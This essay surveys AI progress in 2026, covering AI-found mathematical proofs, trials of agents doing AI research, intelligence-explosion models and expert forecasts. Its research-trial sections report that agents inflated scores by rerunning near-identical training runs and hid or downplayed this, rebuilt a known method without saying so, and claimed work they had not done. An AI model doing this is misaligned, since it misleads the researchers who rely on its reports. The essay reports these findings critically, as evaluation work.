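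The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth. In September, OpenAI proved that it can break down, reaching infinite speed under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, as reported in Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. The dispute makes it hard to say how much of the central idea came from people. In November, also with a lot of help from AI, Buckmaster and Alpöge published the stronger result that a flow can break down without any outside force.

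The Unique Games Conjecture is about puzzles in which each rule links two unknowns, so that choosing one determines the other. According to the conjecture, it is NP-hard to tell puzzles in which some solution satisfies nearly all the rules from puzzles in which no solution satisfies more than a few. Computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for NP-hard problems. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is also NP-hard. OpenAI released an AI proof in October. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. This is the clearest evidence of a new idea in any of the four results, because a specialist would probably have recognised an old one.

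The third result concerns multiplying two large n-by-n tables of numbers. The method taught in schools takes about n^3 operations. Over several decades, people had reduced the exponent to about 2.37, and many expected the true limit to be 2. In October, OpenAI published a method with an exponent of 9/4, and in November an AI-generated proof established that no method can have a lower one. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4* (Andreas Maier, 2026) describes both. Ignoring constant factors, the new method reduces the work for 1,000-by-1,000 tables from about 13 million operations to 5.6 million. AI built on people's close study of the problem, but the November proof probably took more than combining known methods, since it had to rule out every faster method anyone could invent.

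The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which control how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. If the hypothesis is true, a standard estimate of how many primes lie below a trillion (there are about 37.6 billion) is off by at most about 1.1 million. On 20 November, Alpöge announced a proof found with Claude. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises Alpöge's account, in which Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

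Nobody can yet say how original the Riemann proof is. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran past 250,000 pages, according to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026). In March, the mathematician Terence Tao had said that a proof would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Alpöge's description sounds more like the second. Mathematicians are also still checking a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. If it is correct, people were about to prove the hypothesis anyway.

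### What checking contributes

These results strongly support the optimists. Language models and the agents built on them can now do some of the hardest work in mathematics, and at least one of their proofs contains an idea that surprised a specialist. If the current approach has a fundamental limit, the evidence for it has to come from outside mathematics.

Mathematics is unusually well suited to current methods, however, because a program can check a proof. Suppose each of 10,000 agents has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a correct proof. At least one will almost certainly succeed, and the checker will pick it out. Without a checker, somebody would have to read through thousands of wrong proofs to find about ten correct ones.

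Checking also stops errors from accumulating, which LeCun worries will happen in long answers. Lean reports each invalid step, so whoever is writing a 17-million-line proof can fix each mistake and continue.

A checker can't tell a mathematician which approach is promising, so a person or machine still has to choose well among countless possible directions. In the Riemann proof, Alpöge made some of those choices. People also have to confirm that the statement proved in Lean is the one they care about, as Yates (2026) points out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*. Two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library did this within a day for the Riemann hypothesis, but no business could confirm so quickly that it had chosen the right strategy.

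Williams thinks AI might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. People who are brilliant at one kind of reasoning are usually at least competent at others, but AI models may not be, because developers train them heavily on some kinds of task and hardly at all on others.

### Uneven ability at work

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. According to Newsroom America, some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at judgement than at programming. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs clearly useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

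OpenAI's records of its own research show equally uneven results. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex programming tasks involving inference. Overall, they complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. This corresponds to a 50% time horizon of roughly three hours, whereas a model had already reached at least 16 hours on METR's tasks in the spring.

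The gap is larger when the work has to be reliable. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares figures from inside OpenAI and Google with time horizons estimated from the same models' test scores. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is rough, because Naam had to convert index scores into time horizons, and a company's staff may give agents vaguer instructions than METR does. But vague instructions are part of most jobs, so the tests probably overstate how much ordinary work AI can finish.

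Finished output has also grown much less than activity. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Downloads didn't keep up with coding activity either.

A calculation shows how both figures could be right. Suppose writing code is 36% of the work needed for a release, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast. Each release then takes 0.64 + 0.36 ÷ 2.8 = 0.77 of the original time, so a team can produce 30% more releases. Even if AI wrote code instantly, the team could produce only 56% more, because people would still have to decide what to build, test it and agree to publish it. AI would have to take over those jobs too to bring much larger gains.

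This may change as agents improve, and the number of releases is an imperfect measure, since one release could contain far more than another. AI developers face the same measurement problem. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers write code faster and run more experiments, but that overall progress probably won't speed up as much.

### What the trends can predict

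The time horizon has been a useful guide to the near future, though simple extrapolations have tended to be too low. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a guess of 24 hours, which allowed for faster growth. Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours by February, and Mythos at least 16 by May.

The same data support very different forecasts for several years ahead. Epoch AI found that more than one accelerating curve predicted recent results well, so it could not settle on a growth rate. A curve that will eventually flatten can also look exponential for a long time. In a standard S-curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the ceiling has been reached. With a ceiling of 1,000 hours, a 16-hour horizon would be growing only 1.6% more slowly than with no ceiling, a difference too small to detect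 in measurements as uncertain as METR's.

The choice of scale for the y-axis also affects a chart's shape. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* contrasts measures of AI with temperature, where one more degree always means the same increase in heat. No measure of AI has this property. METR's results form a straight line when plotted as the logarithm of task length and a steep curve when plotted in hours, so no one can tell from a chart's shape alone whether AI progress is speeding up or slowing down.

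The time horizon kept growing while developers moved from larger pretraining runs to reasoning training, and it grew faster afterwards, so a smooth trend doesn't show that AI progressed without new ideas. Anyone who extends the trend to 2030 assumes that developers will keep finding methods as productive as reasoning training, whether refinements or breakthroughs.

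## Whether AI can make the breakthroughs itself

So far, people have found most of the new methods that keep AI improving. If AI could find them, the choice between scaling and breakthroughs would matter less, because developers could scale up existing systems until those systems made the missing breakthroughs. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) notes that scientists have speculated about self-improving machines for decades. The leading AI companies now say they are building automated researchers.

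Sceptics can answer that current systems can't invent what would replace them. If models lack good judgement, lasting memory or the ability to form new concepts, they may lack what a researcher needs to find the missing ideas. The abstraction barrier that Genewein and colleagues describe would apply to ideas about AI as much as to physics. A model that only recombines what people have written could keep improving the transformer without ever inventing its successor. Running many copies wouldn't help if they all had the same limitation.

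But inventors don't need to have the abilities they create. AlphaGo's developers could not have beaten the Go champions it defeated, and a model that can't learn on the job might still devise a training method for one that can. The sceptical argument works only if AI research requires the abilities that AI lacks. The mathematical proofs of 2026 show that AI can produce new ideas where a program checks each step. But checking an idea about AI usually takes training runs, which are slow and expensive and give slightly different results each time.

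### Trials on open-ended research

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether a model could match a recent human discovery it had never seen. The discovery was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a post-training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a technique that beat a strong existing one. They had no internet access and had to do the whole job, from thinking of an idea to deciding when to give up on it.

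Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain when assessed generously, but it made training much slower. At similar training times, and without the improvements that broke the rules, it achieved 15%. Sol also seems to have copied methods it already knew. Fable 5 achieved 2% of SDPO's gain, which is effectively no improvement.

Both models inflated their scores by repeating nearly identical training runs. If results vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average, even if the new method does nothing. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that it was rerunning "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned this only in passing in its final write-up. Sol didn't mention its reruns.

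Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without saying so, while Fable 5.1 tried the method and abandoned it after several bad results. Even with the paper available, no model matched the original result. The models therefore struggled to carry out a good idea as well as to come up with one.

Research also involves deciding which experiments would answer a question. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) tested this with two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One was about the personas language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model was built for. For each paper, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 received the research question, six days, $3,000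 for model use, and GPUs for experiments. The original authors then graded the paper the agent wrote on the conference's scale of 1 to 6.

They gave one paper a 2 (reject) and the other a 1 (strong reject). The agents had done all the engineering without help, including fixing faulty machines and running hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own. But the agents dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small tests on hand-picked or synthetic data. In one run, the agent planned to explore three methods for 36 to 48 hours but stopped after five hours. In the other, the agent tried a few signals, none of which worked, and concluded that no such signal could work.

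Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, although neither paper had met the agents' own standard. AI reviewers had pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later raised, but the agents added caveats when they should have redesigned the experiments. A repeat of one trial with GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in nearly all the same ways.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge in their essay on the study, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), that they are known for a particular position on self-improving AI. A more basic problem is that neither this trial nor Epoch AI's had a human comparison group. Many capable researchers would also fail these tests, since NeurIPS rejects about three-quarters of submissions and Epoch AI chose a paper that had already succeeded.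 Still, scores of 1 and 2 are well below acceptance, and a good researcher would have used the time and money that the AI left unused.

### Tuning a recipe

AI does much better when each experiment returns a clear score. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs by 18 models on a contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss in as few steps as possible. The agents started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps, and the best human attempt needed 2,600. Fable 5 got down to 2,726, closing 82% of the gap, while Sol closed 36%.

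The best models showed some research skill. They repeated borderline tests before deciding, and after changing the recipe they went back to ideas that had failed earlier. Fable 5 tried pairs of changes that were harmful separately but useful together. But none of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. The starting recipe already included Muon, a way of adjusting a network's weights that people had invented in 2024.

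Fable 5 therefore closed 82% of the gap in the speedrun and 2% in Epoch AI's trial. Compute doesn't explain the difference, because the speedrun took 8.7 days on eight chips, or at most 1,700 GPU-hours, a little over half of what Epoch AI provided. The more likely reason is that many small changes can add up to a record in the speedrun, while Epoch AI wanted a new technique that beat a strong method. This looks a lot like the difference between refinement and something more original, although SDPO itself is far from a breakthrough on the scale of the transformer.

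### Whether people can trust the results

Some agents also report work they haven't done. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, gave nine agents 15 unpublished research directions, mostly from scientists at US national laboratories in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. The agents received each scientist's conditions for success in advance. None of their 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the agents claimed work they hadn't done, described methods that didn't match their code, or gave numbers that contradicted their own records.

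The standard was strict, since a paper failed if it missed a single condition. If a paper had 30 conditions and a 97% chance of meeting each, it would pass only 40% of the time. But that strictness can't excuse invented work. The newest models did better on the integrity check, which GPT-5.6 Sol passed on 6 of its 15 papers and GPT-6 Astra on 11, though Astra was also the automatic judge and may have favoured its own way of working.

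In Kirgis and colleagues' trial, the agents had the opposite fault and gave up claims too readily. Either way, a person has to check the work carefully, which limits how much research a company can safely hand over to AI. In June, METR (2026) judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. Much stronger models have come out since, but according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra both fell short of Epoch's employee standard when it tried them on its own staff's work in November.

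### What AI companies report

Companies' own figures suggest far more automation. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. Anthropic did the counting itself, but a company has good reason to be careful in such a filing. However, these figures only measure code, much of which could be routine, and engineers still direct and review the work.

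Anthropic's September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development addresses the question more directly. The company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used ratings from its own models, so Claude was in effect assessing itself. If those ratings were consistently generous, both figures would be too high, so the steep rise is more believable than the exact level. The 26% also measures how much of the work Claude led, not how important that work was, and AI probably leads the easier projects first.

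Sarma and colleagues consider AI's contribution to AI research the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains. They suggest that forecasters who expect slow progress should revise their assumptions if AI substantially automates more than half of this research. Anthropic's figure is about half that threshold, if leading a project counts as substantially automating it.

The trials and the company figures can both be right, because AI research consists of many kinds of work. Epoch AI has listed over sixty tasks and rated how far current AI automates each one, from 0 to 5. The Decoder reports that OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol handle the post-training of a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague prompt. Sol had to find suitable training settings, choose the chips, start the run and check that it was working. OpenAI says this saved researchers several weeks, but Sol didn't need to invent a training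 method.

In *Automating AI Research* (2026), published in his newsletter Import AI, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark argues that AI already automates a major part of AI research, which speeds up everyone working on it. He concedes that there is little evidence of AI having paradigm-shifting insights. Even if it never does, he expects better engineering alone to produce companies that move much faster.

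### The feedback loop

Large amounts of ordinary research could make AI progress accelerate without any single brilliant idea. Better AI adds research effort, but each further improvement is harder to find than the last. Tom Davidson modelled these opposing effects in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), in which AI gradually takes over the tasks involved in improving software and chips. Later versions, such as Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), ask what would happen if only software improved and the number of chips stayed the same. A simple form of the model is:

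g = c × R^λ ÷ A^β

A is the efficiency of AI software, g is its growth rate, R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ sets how much extra effort helps, and is usually below 1 because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find.

While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, doubling the software's efficiency allows twice as many AI researchers to run on the same chips. R is then proportional to A, and g is proportional to A^(λ − β). Growth speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is smaller. Davidson calls the ratio λ/β "r", so the threshold is r = 1.

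Suppose the first doubling of A takes 12 months and λ is 1. If β is 0.5, r is 2 and each doubling takes 71% as long as the one before, so the doublings take 12 months, 8.5, 6, 4.2 and so on. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times more efficient and take just over three years. If β is 1.5, r is 0.67 and each doubling takes 41% longer than the one before, so the doublings take 12 months, 17, 24, 34 and so on, and ten take 75 years.

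The accelerating case is called hyperbolic growth and, like the OECD's fastest curve, it would reach infinity in finite time. Genewein and colleagues point out that such growth usually meets limits and levels off into an S-shaped curve long before then, but nobody knows where those limits are for AI research.

Acceleration can also be gentle. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, then r is 1.2, and ten doublings take seven and a half years, compared with ten years at a constant rate. Davidson and Houlden's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025) uses 1.2 as its central estimate of r, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. It also allows for a jump in speed when AI first takes over the research, and for a ceiling on efficiency. It gives about a 60% chance that full automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress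 more than ten. These percentages depend heavily on judgement, since nobody has observed a fully automated AI company.

Below the threshold, AI can still improve quickly, but only as long as companies keep adding chips. Suppose λ is 1 and β is 2, so r is 0.5. If the number of chips and software efficiency both double each year, research effort grows fourfold. The difficulty of finding ideas also grows fourfold (2^2), so software efficiency keeps doubling every year. This would be rapid progress in the sense of the 2024 and 2025 reports.

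### Experiments need compute

Researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and the software-only version of the model holds the number of chips fixed. Kapoor and Narayanan cite Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that says the slowest part of a process limits the whole. If half of a project's time is spent waiting for training runs, and AI does everything else 100 times faster, the project finishes only twice as fast. If waiting takes a tenth of the time, it finishes about nine times as fast.

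If this objection is right, AI may be on the other side of the threshold. Suppose compute for experiments matters as much as researchers do, so that quadrupling the AI researchers on a fixed number of chips only doubles R. That halves the effective λ, which lowers an r of 1.2 to 0.6.

Davidson replies that better software also reduces the compute that experiments need. A lab that can train a test model with half the compute can run twice as many tests on the same chips. If the compute needed for every experiment fell as fast as A rose, r would return to 1.2. AI researchers could also choose experiments more carefully, stop hopeless ones early and learn more from small models.

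Those savings apply to experiments of a fixed size, but they help less if researchers have to test ideas on models close to the largest they can train. Past gains suggest that they often do, since some of the most valuable changes showed their full benefit only at scale. Whitfill and Wu tried to answer this question in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data from four AI companies. In one version of their analysis, researchers and compute could easily substitute for each other. When Whitfill and Wu accounted for the growing size of leading models, they found the opposite.

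A breakthrough could also change the conditions this argument assumes. For example, an architecture that learned from far less data would make large experiments cheaper. None of these models can predict when a person or an AI will find such a breakthrough.

### Naam's case for a weak loop

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but doubts that this will lead to an explosion. Naam estimates that the feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. That puts its present strength at about 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 is the threshold, well below Davidson and Houlden's whole range for r. In the simplest kind of loop with a strength of 0.2, each gain leads to another a fifth as large, and the later gains add up to only a quarter of the original.

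Naam cites evidence from OpenAI, whose researchers used 124 times as many tokens each but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. If the extra tokens caused all of that increase, each doubling of AI use brought about 7% more experiments. Naam also cites Anthropic's report that more powerful AI has been key to maintaining the current pace of progress. If so, some of AI's help goes towards keeping up that pace as ideas get harder to find.

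The number of experiments is an imperfect measure of research, because a lab with a fixed supply of chips might use AI to run better experiments instead of more of them. Measuring the loop while people are still part of it is also a problem. If researchers spend their time reviewing AI's work, extra AI output mostly waits for review, and its benefit could jump once AI can do the reviewing. Naam replies, correctly, that full automation would not remove the diminishing returns, but a partly automated company can't easily measure the size of those returns. Naam says the estimate needs better data, and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

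A company could also run far more agents in parallel. *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, 2026) argues that extra agents mostly make work faster, and that their benefit on harder problems shrinks quickly and may level off. For example, if 10,000 agents work independently and each has a one-in-a-billion chance of solving a problem, they will all fail 99.999% of the time.

The obvious counterexample is OpenAI's proof about fluid flow, which thousands of agents produced. Agents that build on one another's partial results can do much better than independent ones. But OpenAI's agents had a precise goal, and a program could check their proof. An agent looking for the successor to the transformer has no such checker, and its partial results may not show whether it is getting closer.

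Given the trials and Naam's arguments, current AI probably couldn't run the whole loop alone. But breakthroughs could still come sooner than they used to, because people can have the idea and leave most of the testing to AI. If breakthroughs would otherwise come once a decade on average, and AI's help doubles that rate, the chance of at least one within three years rises from 26% to 45%.

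## What experts expect

Governments and investors must make decisions before the evidence settles whether AI needs a breakthrough, so they often turn to expert opinion. Researchers have asked experts whether current methods are enough and when AI will reach human level. The answers to these two questions are only loosely related, because an expert can think AI needs a new idea and still expect somebody to find it within a few years.

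### Whether scaling is enough

Sceptics often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), published in March 2025. Of the 475 respondents, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

Few of these researchers believed that bigger models alone would be enough. But many optimists could have given the same answer, because the optimists in Bengio's 2024 report expected human-level AI to require some moderate new ideas as well as much more compute. The 76% figure also doesn't show how long respondents thought it would take to find the missing ideas.

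The meaning of "current approaches" has also changed since then. Reasoning models were only a few months old in March 2025, so some respondents may have been thinking mainly of larger pretraining runs. If so, they were right that developers would need something else, and reasoning training soon supplied part of it.

Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which assesses the field every five years, reached a similar judgement on 10 November 2026. *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Michael Wooldridge of Oxford chaired the panel of twelve, which included Peter Norvig, Toby Walsh and Sara Hooker. The panel members credit scaling with the main advances of the past five years, but think developers are running short of new, high-quality data and that compute for leading models costs too much. They expect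 the next phase to depend on better algorithms, smaller models and more time for models to reason.

*AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reports that the panel sees the frontier "shifting" towards reasoning and inference-time compute. Giving a model more time to reason is also a form of scaling, so the panel's conclusion is weaker than the headline about scaling reaching its limits. The panel also says that if the current pace continues, the next five years should surprise people as much as the last five did.

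The panel warned that its report would be out of date by the time anyone read it, and what it said about pretraining was out of date within two weeks, when OpenAI published its pretraining losses. Losses at OpenAI and Anthropic fell faster during 2026, which is hard to reconcile with a serious shortage of data at those companies. The panel's view of algorithms is better supported, since most of the Claude models released in 2026 used far less training compute than the largest known runs.

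### When AI will reach human level

The largest survey of when researchers expect AI to outperform people is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Katja Grace and colleagues. In 2023 they questioned 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. In a similar survey a year earlier, the median was 2060.

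Grace and colleagues also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, which they called full automation of labour. The median answer was 2116, 69 years later than for every task. This is strange, because an occupation consists of tasks. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to adoption, since full automation also requires companies to use the technology. But the survey told respondents to ignore adoption and consider only feasibility, so the wording of the questions probably accounts for most of the gap. Perhaps people who read "task" think of something a computer might do, while those who read "occupation" think of a nurse or a judge.

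Other forecasts have also moved earlier. In 2020, the median forecast for AGI on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, was about 2070. By early 2026, it was about 2033. Metaculus's criteria for AGI are easier to meet than most definitions, because the website needs a clear test for deciding who was right.

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* (2020) instead estimated how much computation the human brain does, then projected when developers could afford to train a model on a comparable scale. Its median forecast for transformative AI was around 2050. Sarma and colleagues report that the same method, with newer figures for compute and algorithmic efficiency, gives central estimates around 2030. But estimates of the brain's computation vary by orders of magnitude, and nobody has shown that matching it would produce general intelligence.

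Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined a limited set of historical predictions and found that they tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when people made them. Recent forecasts don't follow that pattern. The median forecast in Grace's surveys was 38 years away in 2022 and 24 years away in 2023. Over six years, the Metaculus forecast went from 50 years away to about seven.

Sarma and colleagues think the evidence is stronger because several independent methods agree on the direction. But the forecasters have all watched the same models improve. When a new release impresses survey respondents, website users and model builders, they may all revise their dates because of it, and they could all be overreacting.

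### A panel's view of 2030

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, repeatedly surveys the same experts through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. It published the first results in November 2025. According to its summary, the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress, leaving about 49% for something in between.

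In the rapid scenario, AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes every human software engineer and independently develops cures for cancer. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant but doesn't transform much.

A critic objected that the summary misstates the question. Panellists predicted what share of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. A panellist who was sure that progress would be moderate, but expected 23% of the others to call it rapid, would answer 23% for the rapid scenario while giving it no chance of happening. The summary is more accurate if panellists expect to agree by 2030. If they were sure the vote would be unanimous, the share they predicted on average for a scenario would equal its probability.

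Because panellists choose the "best match" among the scenarios, the 23% is not the probability that AI will do everything on the rapid scenario's list. If AI in 2030 outcompetes every software engineer and does research very quickly but still writes mediocre novels, many panellists might reasonably choose the rapid scenario.

The same panel disagreed widely about mathematics. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30% or less. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem ten months after the results came out.

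### RAND's three groups

Sarma and colleagues sort expert opinion into three groups, which they call scaling maximalists, paradigm shift advocates and economic skeptics. They divide the second group into a nearer and a more sceptical end:

| Group | What they expect | Implied dates |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling maximalists | AGI from current architectures, with small improvements and growing help from AI itself | Late 2020s to early 2030s |
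| Paradigm shift advocates, nearer end | AGI after targeted changes to architecture | Mid-2030s to 2040s |
| Paradigm shift advocates, sceptical end | No AGI until something replaces much of deep learning | 2050s or later |
| Economic skeptics | Perhaps very capable AI soon, but slow economic change | Economic transformation in the 2040s or later |

Unlike the other two groups, the economic skeptics focus on how quickly AI will change the economy. An economic skeptic could agree with a scaling maximalist that AGI will exist by 2030 and still expect most workplaces to change little for years, because companies have to reorganise, regulators have to approve new uses, and manufacturers have to build robots. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across whole industries lagged by two to four decades.

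Their opponents point out that software spreads much faster than electric motors. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, and a sufficiently capable AI could itself help companies adopt it. Both sides can cite the evidence so far, since people took up AI very quickly but a study of Denmark found hardly any effect on the labour market up to early 2024. One possible explanation is what economists call the productivity J-curve, in which companies spend years on training and reorganisation before a new technology pays off. During those years, it is hard to tell whether the technology will eventually transform the economy.

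Some members of the first two groups are also closer on timing than the dates in the table suggest. In October 2024, Yann LeCun, whom RAND places among the paradigm shift advocates, wrote that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic and RAND's example of a scaling maximalist, wrote that month that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026. LeCun thinks language models are fundamentally the wrong approach, yet the earlier part of his range is well before the median in Grace's survey. He and Amodei disagree more about which method will work than about how long it will take.

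### Forecasters who changed their dates

Readers can learn more from a detailed forecast that is later revised than from a survey, because they can see what changed the forecasters' minds. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, is the best-known example. In it, AI takes over all coding at a leading company in early 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year.

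The scenario shows the course of events its authors considered most likely, which can come earlier than their median forecast. For example, a forecaster might give 2027 a 15% chance, more than any other year, and spread the other 85% over the following two decades. The median could then easily fall in the 2030s.

Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, checked its 2025 predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026). They calculated that measured progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, had reached 74.5% by mid-2025, below the predicted 85%. OpenAI's revenue had slightly exceeded the forecast, at about $20 billion a year against $18 billion.

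In July 2026 they raised the estimate to 75% after a preliminary look at newer data. Todd (2026) cites a later figure of 70% to 90% in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

Small changes in this percentage move the dates by months. Publication came 21 months before the start of 2027. At 65% of the predicted pace, that period lengthens to 32 months, so AI would take over coding around December 2027 and superintelligence would follow in mid-2029. At 75%, the same events would happen around August 2027 and December 2028. However, Lifland and Kokotajlo expect growth in compute and staff to slow. When they allowed for this at the 65% pace, their model gave mid-2028 to mid-2030.

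Their personal forecasts in February were later still. Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding was 2029, with superintelligence about a year later. Lifland's was in the early 2030s, with superintelligence about two years later.

The grades depend on the authors' own choices. They averaged the results within each category of prediction first, which gave 65%, but averaging all the predictions together would have given 75%. Their published chart of time horizons also contained an error. Real progress was 0.66 times as fast as the charted curve but 1.04 times as fast as the curve their model should have produced. They disclose all this, which makes the exercise more credible, but a stricter or more lenient grader could reach a noticeably different figure.

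The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind more abruptly. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November, he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason is how quickly AI advanced in mathematics.

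The mathematical results are a reason to revise expectations somewhat, since they show that current methods can produce original ideas. But they are a good guide to how well AI will do AI research only if AI becomes much better at work with slow, unclear feedback, such as inventing a new training technique.

Ege Erdil, one of the researchers who corrected the Chinchilla formula, remains more cautious. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published on 27 November, he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040.

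Erdil's two estimates refer to different events. If they described the same event, they would imply a chance of about 10% a year until 2029 and only about 4% a year from then until 2040. That drop would make sense if rapid growth in compute and investment gives AI a good chance now but can't continue for long.

Amodei's predicted dates have changed the least. After the October 2024 essay, Anthropic told the American government in March 2025 that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. In January 2026, Amodei predicted that models would reach the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years, or by January 2028 at the latest. AI has arguably reached that level in mathematics already, so the prediction now depends on fields such as biology, where experiments take time.

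### How the forecasts have turned out

Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, compared about 18 months of forecasts with the results. Many of them came from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which Todd had joined:

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
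| LiveCodeBench Pro, difficult programming problems | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

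Todd's forecasts for the first two were already more optimistic than most. The general public and the superforecasters, people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was.

The biggest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, over 1,000 researchers who had published at top conferences estimated when AI would solve an important open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median estimate was about 2054. Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

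Part of the explanation is that people can mistake exponential growth for linear growth. If a model's score on a hard test keeps doubling at a steady rate, it rises from 10% to 20% as quickly as it rose from 2% to 4%. But someone who sees a score rise from 2% to 4% may expect only two more points next time. Forecasters in early 2025 also didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and Todd often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one.

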